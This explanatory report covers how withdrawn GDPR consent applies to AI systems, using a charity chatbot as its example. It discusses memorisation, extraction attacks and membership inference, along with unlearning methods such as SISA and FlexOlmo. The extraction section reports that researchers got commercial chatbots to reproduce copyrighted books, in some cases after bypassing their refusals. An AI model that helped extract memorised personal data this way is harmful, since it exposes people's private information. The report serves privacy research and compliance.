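# Retrieval-time exclusion versus unlearning as ways to honor withdrawn consent

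## Withdrawn consent and the places a person's data can sit in an AI system

Withdrawal of consent is a person's decision to end a permission they gave for the use of their data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)), gives people this right. The controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, has to act on the withdrawal. When the data is an address on a mailing list, the controller finds the address and deletes it. Removal is harder in an AI system because one person's text can be in several places and forms, including the numbers inside a trained model, where nobody can locate it.

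Developers who want a chatbot to draw on people's writing can keep that writing in a searchable store outside the model and have software fetch passages from it when somebody asks a question, or they can train the model on the writing. When a writer withdraws consent, a developer with a store deletes or blocks the writer's entries so that the software no longer fetches them. This is called retrieval-time exclusion. A developer with a trained model has to retrain it without the text, adjust it so that it behaves as if it had never seen the text, or leave it unchanged and block certain answers. Retraining and adjusting are both called unlearning. A developer who has used the same text both ways has to deal with both the store and the model.

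### Withdrawing, objecting and opting out

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a controller needs at least one of six legal grounds to process personal data. One is consent. The others cover processing that is necessary for a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, so long as the person's own interests do not override them. Health information also needs an exception under Article 9, which otherwise forbids its use. The most relevant exception here is the person's explicit consent.

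Under Article 7(3) a person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing has to be as easy as consenting was. The same paragraph protects the controller's past: whatever it lawfully did with the data before the withdrawal stays lawful. Article 17(1)(b) covers what the controller still holds. If the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing rested, and the controller has no other legal ground, it must erase the data without undue delay. A demand under Article 17 is an erasure request. (The UK's Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, has the same wording on this point.)

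The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how the two articles relate in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). On the Board's reading, the controller must stop the processing that relied on consent, and must delete the data unless another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping it. A shop that holds a customer's details partly under a contract may keep those the contract requires. But it may not switch to claiming a legitimate interest once the customer withdraws consent, because it has to decide on the legal basis before it collects the data.

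Under Article 17(3), the right to erasure does not apply where processing is necessary for free expression, legal duties, public tasks, public health, legal claims, or archiving or research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair.

A person whose words a developer scraped from the public web has usually not consented, so she has no consent to withdraw. Developers often rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for such training, a practice whose legality has been in dispute, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade article. She can instead object under Article 21, but this right is weaker than the right to withdraw consent, which requires no reason and doesn't let the controller weigh its interests against hers. To object, she must give reasons that relate to her particular situation, and the controller may continue if it can demonstrate compelling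 grounds that override her interests. Article 17(1)(c) requires erasure only if no such grounds exist.

That difference could soon affect more people. The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, in November 2025, and the member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick, a new Article 88bis would let controllers develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, while keeping the right to object. The campaign group noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”*, argues that the right to object is no added safeguard, since it would apply anyway. Some of the people who would have to administer the rule also oppose it. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial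 services were against it. The proposal is not yet law, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026), which KIberblick expects in February 2027.

The member states' draft is narrower for health data. Such data could remain in a training set only as an unintended residue, and a controller that found any would have to delete it or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties. An organisation that gathers health stories on purpose would seem to fall outside that exception and would still need consent or another ground in Article 9.

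Authors' opt-outs come from copyright law and apply to works, regardless of whom they are about. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. A novelist can therefore opt out a novel that contains no personal data. A patient cannot opt out a journalist's article about her, though she may have rights over the data in it. The directive also has no counterpart to Article 17(1)(b) of the GDPR, which requires erasure when a person withdraws consent and there is no other legal ground for the processing.

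### A charity's chatbot, and the terms needed to describe it

Suppose a charity for people with a chronic illness runs a members-only forum. It wants a chatbot to answer newcomers' questions the way experienced members would, and it asks members for explicit consent to use their posts. Most agree. A year after launch, one member withdraws her consent for twelve posts about her illness. She stays a member and is happy for the charity to keep using her other posts. The charity can keep her name and address on the membership roll because it needs them for its contract with her, but it has no legal ground other than consent for using the twelve posts.

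The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word comes next. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. In symbols, each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*, where *L* is the size of the error, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. The charity took a ready-made model and trained it further on the forum posts, which engineers call fine-tuning.

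That formula shows why deletion is difficult. How far one post shifted the weights depended on their values at the time, and therefore on all the earlier training text. Every later shift depended in turn on that one. Subtracting the post's shift afterwards would not produce the model the charity would have had without the post.

The charity also loaded the posts into a retrieval store, a searchable collection of texts outside the model's weights. The software splits each post into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a newcomer asks about fatigue, the software computes an embedding of the question, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model uses them to write an answer. None of these steps changes the model's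 weights.

One of her sentences can therefore reach a stranger in two ways. The software may fetch it from the store, or the model may produce it from the weights alone if it has memorised the sentence, meaning that training left it there in a form someone can extract. Models memorise some of their training text, and *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure in machine learning, lists studies in which models leaked personal data word for word or nearly so. An extraction attack is an attempt to make a system output data from its training set or retrieval store. Membership inference is an attempt to tell only whether a given record was in the training set or the store. For a patients' forum, that can be enough to do harm, because learning that a named woman's posts were in the data amounts to learning her diagnosis.

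### Where the twelve posts are

The raw files are the easiest to delete. The posts sit in the forum's database and in any exports the charity's staff made from it, so the charity has to delete those rows and files. If it sent an export to a contractor, Article 19 requires it to tell the contractor about the erasure too, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The training set is a different collection, because developers rarely train on raw files. According to Graßhoff and colleagues, they usually strip out names, filter, label, and augment the data first, and sometimes generate synthetic examples from the real ones. One post may then become four training examples, none of which carries her username. Deletion here means removing every example derived from the twelve posts, which the charity can do reliably only if somebody kept a record linking examples to posts.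 The examples can still be personal data without her username, because data is personal if it relates to someone identifiable, directly or indirectly, and a rare diagnosis, a town, and a child's age may well identify her together. Deleting the examples keeps the posts out of the next model but does not change the current one.

The weights contain no row that the charity can delete. Unlearning researchers call the data to remove the forget set (her twelve posts) and the data whose effect the developer wants to keep the retain set (all the others). Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model without the forget set. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, without a full retraining, so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the forget set. The charity could also use output suppression, which leaves the weights unchanged and blocks certain answers with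 filters, instructions or refusals. Whichever method it picks, it has to deal with every copy of the model, including any it gave to a partner organisation.

Deletion from the retrieval store means removing her passages and their embeddings, so that the software has nothing of hers to fetch from it. The charity might prefer to flag the entries as barred and leave them in place, which is quicker and easy to undo. The chatbot's next answer would be the same, but the legal position probably would not be, because a barred entry is still stored, and "processing" in Article 4(2) of the GDPR includes storage as well as retrieval and use. Flagging looks more like "restriction of processing", which Article 4(3) defines as marking stored data to limit its future use, than like erasure.

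Her posts can also remain in logs and backups, which people tend to forget. A chatbot's logs may record each question, the passages retrieved and the model's answer, so pieces of her posts could be in the records of other members' conversations. If the charity later fine-tunes on those logs, her words go back into the weights (Graßhoff and colleagues mention that some operators reuse inputs and outputs for training). Backups hold older copies of everything, so restoring one after a crash would bring the posts back. Deletion in either place means finding and erasing the fragments, or setting the whole file to expire soon and making sure that nobody restores or reuses it before then without removing her posts again.

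Organisations struggle with some of this even when no AI is involved. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) rates overall compliance as "average". Deletion from backups was one of seven recurring problems, and the Board is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. Another problem was that some controllers tried to anonymise data instead of deleting it, but used techniques that were too weak.

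The charity has to be able to show that she consented, so it may keep the form she signed. The EDPB's consent guidelines let a controller keep such proof after the processing ends, for as long as a legal duty or a possible legal claim strictly requires, but this does not cover the posts.

### Running the model after the withdrawal

The charity can check whether her posts are still in the files, the store, the logs and the backups, but it cannot check the weights in the same way. For the weights, the text of the GDPR allows two readings of what the charity must do for her.

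On one reading, training was a single act that finished before she withdrew consent. Article 7(3) keeps that act lawful, and the model is its product, like a survey average that researchers don't recompute when a respondent later withdraws. On the other reading, the weights still contain information relating to her, so keeping the weights is storage and answering questions with them is use. Both are ongoing processing based on consent she has withdrawn.

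Proving that the posts were in the training set does not settle which of these readings is right. Graßhoff and colleagues stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data, since it may have retained nothing of a given post and may also generate claims about a person that no post contained. Regulators have therefore tended to look at what the particular model holds. The factual question is what twelve posts leave behind in several billion weights, and whether anyone can find or remove it. The legal question is whether continuing to run a model trained on her posts continues to use her data. If it does, the charity remains in breach for as long as the chatbot runs on those weights, even if it deletes every other copy.

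## How training data stays in model weights and is extracted from them

Training on a post shifts weights that the model also uses to predict every other text, so no particular weight holds any of the twelve posts. The model uses its weights only to compute a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it retains a post, it does so as a tendency to give that post's tokens, in order, unusually high probabilities.

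The tendency arises because training reduces the error on every token alike. Suppose one of the posts reads "I got my diagnosis in Leeds on 9 March." A model trained on enough English will already give "in" a fair probability after "diagnosis". Nothing about English predicts "Leeds" or "9 March", so the error on those tokens can fall much only if the weights encode something specific to this post. The opening words may then be enough to recover the rest. They make "Leeds" likely, and once the model has generated "Leeds", the longer text makes the date likely.

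Researchers disagree about whether a model that can reproduce its training text contains a copy of it. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) say in a footnote to *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that they do not mean a model contains a copy of its data, only that it memorises attributes of the data and can sometimes generate the text from them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier legal article, which held that any text a model can reproduce must be encoded in its parameters because "There is nowhere else it could be." An experiment seems unlikely to settle the disagreement, since both sides accept that the weights produce the text.

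### What counts as extraction

The standard test for verbatim extraction takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it outputs exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). The test usually uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, so a passage either passes or fails.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how greedy decoding, which always picks the model's top choice of token, can miss memorized text. In one example, the correct token was the top choice 36 times in a row but the second choice the 37th time, so the output departed from the passage at that point. Deployed chatbots often choose at random among the likelier tokens instead. With that method, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a user would need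 about six attempts on average.

Probabilistic extraction therefore measures the chance *P* of getting the exact passage in one attempt:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each *p* is the probability of the correct next token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Even if every *p* is 90%, *P* is only about 0.5%, so a passage has a sizeable *P* only if nearly every *p* is close to 100%. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if *P* is at least 0.1%.

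The chance of getting the passage at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. If a sentence from one of the twelve posts has a *P* of 1% when somebody types the sentence before it, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a hundred attempts will produce it at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and three hundred with probability 95%. The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, but Hayes and colleagues point out that this is often easy for data such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, which an attacker can check elsewhere.

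Near-verbatim extraction also counts passages reproduced with small differences. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allow up to five token edits in a 50-token passage and add up the probabilities of the qualifying versions that their search finds. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 0.61% of them word for word. Counting every passage that the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating exactly raised the figure to 1.42%, and allowing small edits raised it to 2.57%. In tests on *The Great Gatsby*, another model had no chance of reproducing some passages exactly but an over 85% chance of reproducing them with small edits, often only a change in the spacing around a dash. Near-verbatim extraction is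 the better measure for privacy, because a passage with a misplaced comma can still reveal someone's diagnosis.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues carried out the original extraction attack on a large language model, obtaining training text from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. They generated a large pool of text and, according to Borkar and colleagues, filtered it by how predictable each passage was for the model. In a 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues prompted models with 50 to 500 tokens from the training data and checked whether the models produced the next 50. Larger models and longer prompts yielded more training text. Other researchers found that text repeated in the training set was also easier to extract.

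Hayes and colleagues later tested the Pythia family of open models on 10,000 examples from the Enron e-mails, a public collection of the bankrupt company's correspondence that was in the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of the examples from the model with 1 billion weights, 1.3% from the 2.8-billion model and 3.07% from the 12-billion model. With no limit on attempts, the figures for the two larger models rose to about 9% and 16%. To check that the models were not producing the e-mails by chance, the researchers also tested the 2.8-billion model on e-mails that were not in its training data. It produced hardly any of them, even after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

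Longer prompts can extract much more of a memorized text. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% using 800-token prompts, though they could not extract parts of other books at any prompt length they tried. Prompt length also matters less for privacy than one might expect from these figures, because an 800-token prompt contains about 600 words of the original text, and an attacker who already has that much of someone's post probably has most of what they wanted.

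These tests work on models that simply continue a text. Chatbots have been further trained to converse, so they tend to reply to a fragment of text instead of completing it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that this further training hides memorised text but doesn't remove it. With only a user's access to ChatGPT, they used repetitive prompts unrelated to the texts in question to obtain long verbatim passages of what was almost certainly training data. OpenAI had not published the training set, so the researchers compared the output with a large substitute collection and counted only exact matches of 50 tokens or more. The longest string they obtained was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

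### Whole books

In 2025 Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used for training. They measured *P* for passages starting every ten characters through each book. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of Books3 passages, but passages with a *P* of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The figure was 0.4% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, although Meta had trained on both books. The researchers also got the model to regenerate almost all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words.

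Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, using ordinary paid access and the opening of each book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied when asked to continue *Harry Potter*, and the researchers recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini, for $2.44, and 70.3% from Grok. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, for about $120, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%, stopping at the end of the first chapter.

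These figures come from the best runs, mostly on books chosen because Llama had memorised them. Most experiments recovered less than 10% of a book. The settings also differed between models, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies. They do show that safeguards on 2025 models could fail to prevent the extraction of memorised text.

How much of this applies to a forum post depends largely on how many copies of it are in the training data. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested the model on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, they could extract only passages that the book quotes from elsewhere, including verses of the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Those passages presumably appeared many times in the web pages used for training. Deleting one source of a text may therefore change very little if other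 copies remain in the training data.

### One person's posts

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest evidence on rare records because they randomly chose how often each text would appear. They inserted biographies, chats and other texts into ordinary training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and trained models of up to 8 billion weights from scratch. Many of the biographies were synthetic, with nine facts each, such as a birthday and an e-mail address.

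When the training data contained sixteen copies of a biography, an attacker who knew most of it could extract a missing fact from the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably improved the same model's predictions of it, but the model began to reproduce it exactly only at sixteen copies.

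A single copy of a text left very little trace in the model trained on 500 billion tokens. The best membership inference test scored 0.571 for biographies inserted once, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.897 for those inserted sixteen times. However, when Wei and colleagues inserted questions from standard benchmarks just once, the models trained on the smaller corpus answered more of them correctly on three of the benchmarks.

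The chats are the data in these experiments that most resemble a forum. For chats inserted 64 times, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username from a list of ten 34% of the time when given a description of the person. It did little better than chance when given a username and asked to pick the matching description.

A text repeated the same number of times also left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. In smaller models, texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts inserted in the last quarter were easier to extract than ones spread over the whole run. So the chance of extracting someone's post looks small if it appears only once, early in training on trillions of tokens.

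The charity's chatbot is a worse case in nearly every respect. Its developers fine-tuned it on the forum, so it was trained on the posts last, as part of a small dataset. Fine-tuning often goes through the same data several times, so the chatbot may have been trained on each post more than once. Forum members also quote one another, so other members' replies may contain copies of her sentences.

She also told her story in twelve posts, which may repeat the same facts in different words. Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of the biographies and could still retrieve the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, their larger model answered questions that gave only a name more accurately after training on rewordings than on identical copies. If the charity's data preparation made four examples of each post, her diagnosis could appear 48 times in the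 training set.

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real e-mail addresses, each once. When they then prompted it with 25,000 random snippets of web text, it produced some of the addresses. Up to a third of the memorisation they observed was what they call assisted, meaning that the model did not produce an address after training on it but did after later training on other text. Text that shared a name with the address usually triggered this. When they removed such text and repeated the training, all but 10 of 177 addresses stopped appearing. Adding more people's addresses to the data also made other people's up to 7.5 times easier to extract.

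E-mail addresses are short and partly guessable, so a model could produce one without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares training text with similar text written after training ended, which a model cannot have memorised. OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from the Wikipedia articles it had trained on and 1.84% of passages from the later articles, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. For 50-token continuations the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so ordinary prediction could explain little of the extraction at that length.

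Borkar's group checked that the models had not produced the addresses before fine-tuning. But a model that has since seen many firstname.lastname addresses might sometimes guess a real one, which would also fit the role of shared names. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning can expose an address seen once, but weaker evidence that it would expose a paragraph seen once.

### When extraction fails

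Average extraction rates are low, at 0.6% of Books3 passages for Llama 3.1 70B and, even with small edits allowed, 2.57% of Wikipedia passages for OLMo 2 32B. A developer can fairly say that most training records never come out of a model. But an erasure request concerns one person's data, and an average doesn't show whether that data can be extracted. Llama's 0.6% covers both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, which the model memorized to very different degrees, and a patient cannot tell which of them her posts resemble.

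The developer might then test her posts and find that none can be extracted. That test would cover only the attacks the developer tried, and a different prompt can succeed where the first one failed. GPT-4.1 refused to go past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but when Ahmed and colleagues prompted it with the openings of later chapters and retried after refusals, they found that this could reveal other memorised text.

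A passage can also be in the weights but be too improbable for anyone to sample. In their 2026 work on first principles, Cooper and colleagues measured this for *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. They took a later book by the same author, published after the model's training, and set the threshold for memorisation at the highest probability of any 50-token passage of the author's new prose. Passages above that threshold cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages with a 95% chance of being generated word for word within 100,000 attempts cover only 12.3%. For the most demanding of the books they tested, the threshold was 10⁻²¹. Sampling a passage that improbable would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

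The faintest traces of training text probably harm nobody for now, because nobody can extract them. But sampling is only one way to search for such text. According to the same paper, the near-verbatim search method has extracted some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating twenty samples. How much text can be extracted in practice depends on the available methods, which improve over time.

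The charity is better placed than an outsider to look for such traces because it has the weights and can compute *P* for each of the twelve posts. The companies behind commercial chatbots generally do not let users see the probabilities. As a baseline, the charity could use posts that members wrote after the fine-tuning. If her posts scored well above those, that would be good evidence of memorisation. If they did not, the charity still could not conclude that the model had retained nothing, because Cooper and colleagues designed the comparison to limit false alarms, but it does not limit misses.

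Even a thorough test applies only to the version of the weights tested. In fine-tuning experiments by Borkar and colleagues, thousands of prompts failed to extract certain addresses from a model, but a later checkpoint produced them after the model had trained on other people's addresses. If the charity tests its chatbot in January, finds nothing and fine-tunes it on new posts in June, it has to test again.

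## Removing data by retraining or by dropping a separately trained part

The charity does not need to find traces of the twelve posts in its chatbot's weights if it can replace those weights with ones the posts never influenced, which is the aim of exact unlearning. A developer could train a model on all the data and then unlearn a record, or train without that record from the start. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines the unlearning as exact if both procedures produce the same distribution of models, meaning that they are equally likely to produce any particular set of weights.

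The definition refers to distributions because training involves chance. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Evidence of exact unlearning therefore has to come from how the developer produced the model, because nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished model.

Retraining from scratch without the forget set meets the definition automatically, so researchers treat it as the reference standard. Differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any one record can change a model, does not meet the definition because the limit is always above zero. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a model with a limit of zero could not learn from its data at all.

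### What retraining costs

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three days. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, or roughly $74,000 if each chip rents for an assumed $2 an hour. Training cost grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so ten times as many of each would cost about a hundred times as much, or over $7 million. Neither figure includes staff or failed runs. Training a large language model may also take months, according to *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies by Oualha (2025), so a developer who retrained after every request would still be handling the first when the next arrived.

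The charity has a much easier task because it used the forum posts only for fine-tuning. It can go back to the ready-made model and repeat the fine-tuning without the twelve posts, which costs a small fraction of what training from scratch would. This is exact unlearning if the ready-made model was not trained on those posts, which is likely for a members-only forum.

Developers who put personal data into the main training run have no such starting point. Several research groups have tried to give them one by arranging training so that each record can influence only a known part of the weights.

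### SISA

The best-known arrangement is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. If the charity used it with 20 shards, it would proceed as follows:

1. It divides the posts into 20 equal groups, called shards, with each post in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
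3. It divides each shard into slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights, then trains on the first two slices and saves again, and continues until the model has trained on all of them.
4. When a newcomer asks a question, all 20 models process it and the software combines their predictions, by majority vote or by averaging the probabilities.

To delete a post, the charity finds the post's shard and slice, loads the weights it saved just before training on that slice, and retrains that shard's model from there without the post. The other 19 models were not trained on the post, so they don't need to change.

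Sharding cuts the retraining for one deletion to a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves less. With *R* slices, the average deletion requires repeating 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the affected model's training, so even a very large number of slices saves only about a third. The saving is limited because each stage goes through all the earlier slices again, which makes the last stages the longest, and nearly every deletion requires repeating them.

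The savings shrink when requests come in together. The chance that one random deletion misses a given shard is 1 − 1/*S*, where *S* is the number of shards, and the chance that *K* deletions all miss it is (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore:

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᴷ)

With 20 shards and 20 deletions this comes to 12.8, so the charity would retrain about 13 of its 20 models. With 60 deletions it comes to 19.1, which is close to retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the speed-up disappeared once there were more than about three times as many requests as shards. The charity could instead handle the 20 requests one by one, which would remove the first people's data sooner but require 20 retrainings, each on a twentieth of the data, or as much work as one full retraining.

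The formula also shows why the charity should keep each member's posts together. This member's twelve posts would fall on about nine of the 20 shards if the charity scattered them at random, but on only one if it assigned each member to a single shard. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping people who seem likely to withdraw, so that most requests fall on a few small shards. They warn that this could make a model less fair, since people from groups that a model treats badly may be the most likely to leave.

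SISA reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested it with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard on two simple tasks, predicting purchases and recognising house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch for 8 requests on the purchase data and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on the house numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Accuracy fell much less when they started from a model already trained on public data. When they trained an ImageNet model on another set of images in 10 shards, the same measure fell by less than a point.

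Despite that last result, SISA makes fine-tuned language models expensive to run. A system with *n* models needs about *n* times the computation for every answer, according to *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024), so the charity would pay to run 20 models for one chatbot. Retraining a model that customers are using also means taking it offline or running without it, according to Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. A developer also has to choose SISA before training starts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) still mentions SISA-like training only as an inspiration for future work.

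### Adapters for groups of records

Much of that expense comes from keeping a complete model for every shard. *SAFE* (2023), a study of image models, proposes one shared model with a small add-on, or adapter, for each shard. A common kind of adapter for language models is LoRA. It leaves an original grid of weights **W** unchanged and adds a correction that is the product of two much thinner grids:

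**W**′ = **W** + **X**ᵀ**Y**

If **W** has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while **X** and **Y**, with eight rows each, together hold about 66,000. Setting **X** or **Y** to zero restores the original weights exactly.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use this property in a method called S³T. They train the adapter in one layer of the model on slice 1, freeze it, train the adapter in the next layer on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If somebody in slice 3 withdraws, the developer keeps the first two adapters and switches off the rest, which may have learned from that slice, without any retraining. But a withdrawal from slice 1 would leave no usable adapters, so the method uses several copies trained with the slices in different orders. A copy trained in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 still has three usable slices after a deletion from slice 1.

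Dividing the training this way reduced accuracy only slightly. Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% on a broad test of knowledge after S³T and 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. With eight slice orders, S³T could handle 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch. However, switching off an adapter to delete one person's data also discards what it learned from everyone else in its slices. The method also assumes that nobody will ask to withdraw data used to train the original model.

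A developer can also fine-tune a separate model on each group's data and merge the models into a single set of weights, so that only one model has to run. To remove a group, the developer merges again without its model. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) found that simple averaging gives poor accuracy when there are many models to merge, and that the usual remedies can make unlearning computationally intensive again. It proposes a new merging method to avoid both problems.

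### FlexOlmo and modules for each data owner

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, extends the idea from fine-tuning to training on billions of tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token.

Dropping an expert from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model would not remove anybody's data. Developers train all the experts together, along with layers that every token passes through, so any text can influence every expert. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that the data to be forgotten consistently activates several experts in DeepSeek and Qwen models.

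Shi and colleagues prevent this mixing by training each expert separately. They first train a public model on data that anyone may use. Each data owner then takes a copy, adds a second expert, freezes everything from the public model, and trains the new expert on its own data. The owner also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that the router uses to decide which tokens to send to that expert. The developers then combine all the owners' experts and router embeddings into one model. No owner has to hand over its data, and the experts work reasonably well together because each was trained alongside the same public model.

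To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router embedding. No other part of the model was trained on that data, so what remains should be the model the other owners would have built without that owner. However, Shi and colleagues describe an optional last step in which they tune all the router embeddings together on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the owners' private data. This step adjusts the remaining embeddings to the presence of the deleted expert, so for strictly exact removal the developer would have to repeat it or leave it out. Leaving it out lowered the model's average score on their tests only slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

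The public model alone averaged 42.4 on the same 31 tasks, so the seven private-style datasets together added ten points, a relative gain of about 24%. (Shi and colleagues give the average gain as 41%, which does not follow from these averages.) The gains were very uneven. The score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 in mathematics but only from 76.0 to 80.7 in news writing. The only removal they tested, that of the news expert, lowered the news writing score and barely affected the other tasks. That is encouraging, but the public model already wrote news fairly well, so removing the mathematics expert would probably hurt performance more.

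The separation has other drawbacks. The full model uses 20 billion weights for each token, compared with the public model's 7 billion, so each answer takes more computation. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8, while a conventional mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data with twice the computation averaged 51.5.

An expert can also leak its data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations closely matched it. They extracted 0.1% of the documents from the public model, which had never seen the data, and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy when training their experts.

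### When one person leaves a dataset

FlexOlmo works well for the owner of a whole dataset, but a member of the charity's forum owns only twelve posts. If the charity had contributed an expert trained on the forum, deleting it would remove her posts along with everyone else's. To honor her withdrawal and keep the others' contributions, the charity would have to retrain its expert without her posts. It could take the expert out of service immediately and add the retrained one later. Nobody else would have to retrain anything, except to repeat the router tuning if they had used it, but her withdrawal would depend on the charity retraining its expert.

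Giving every member a module would remove that dependence, but twelve posts are far too little text to train one on. The largest number of modules tested in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) was 20, and those covered topics in children's stories. A retrieval store keeps members' data separate in a similar way, since each passage is its own entry.

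Roland and colleagues built their method, GRAM, to let a developer switch off dangerous abilities for some users. The model has separate modules for areas such as virology and cybersecurity. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module and, in their main experiment, also updates the shared part of the model half the time. The shared part therefore learns some virology, so switching off the module is not exact unlearning.

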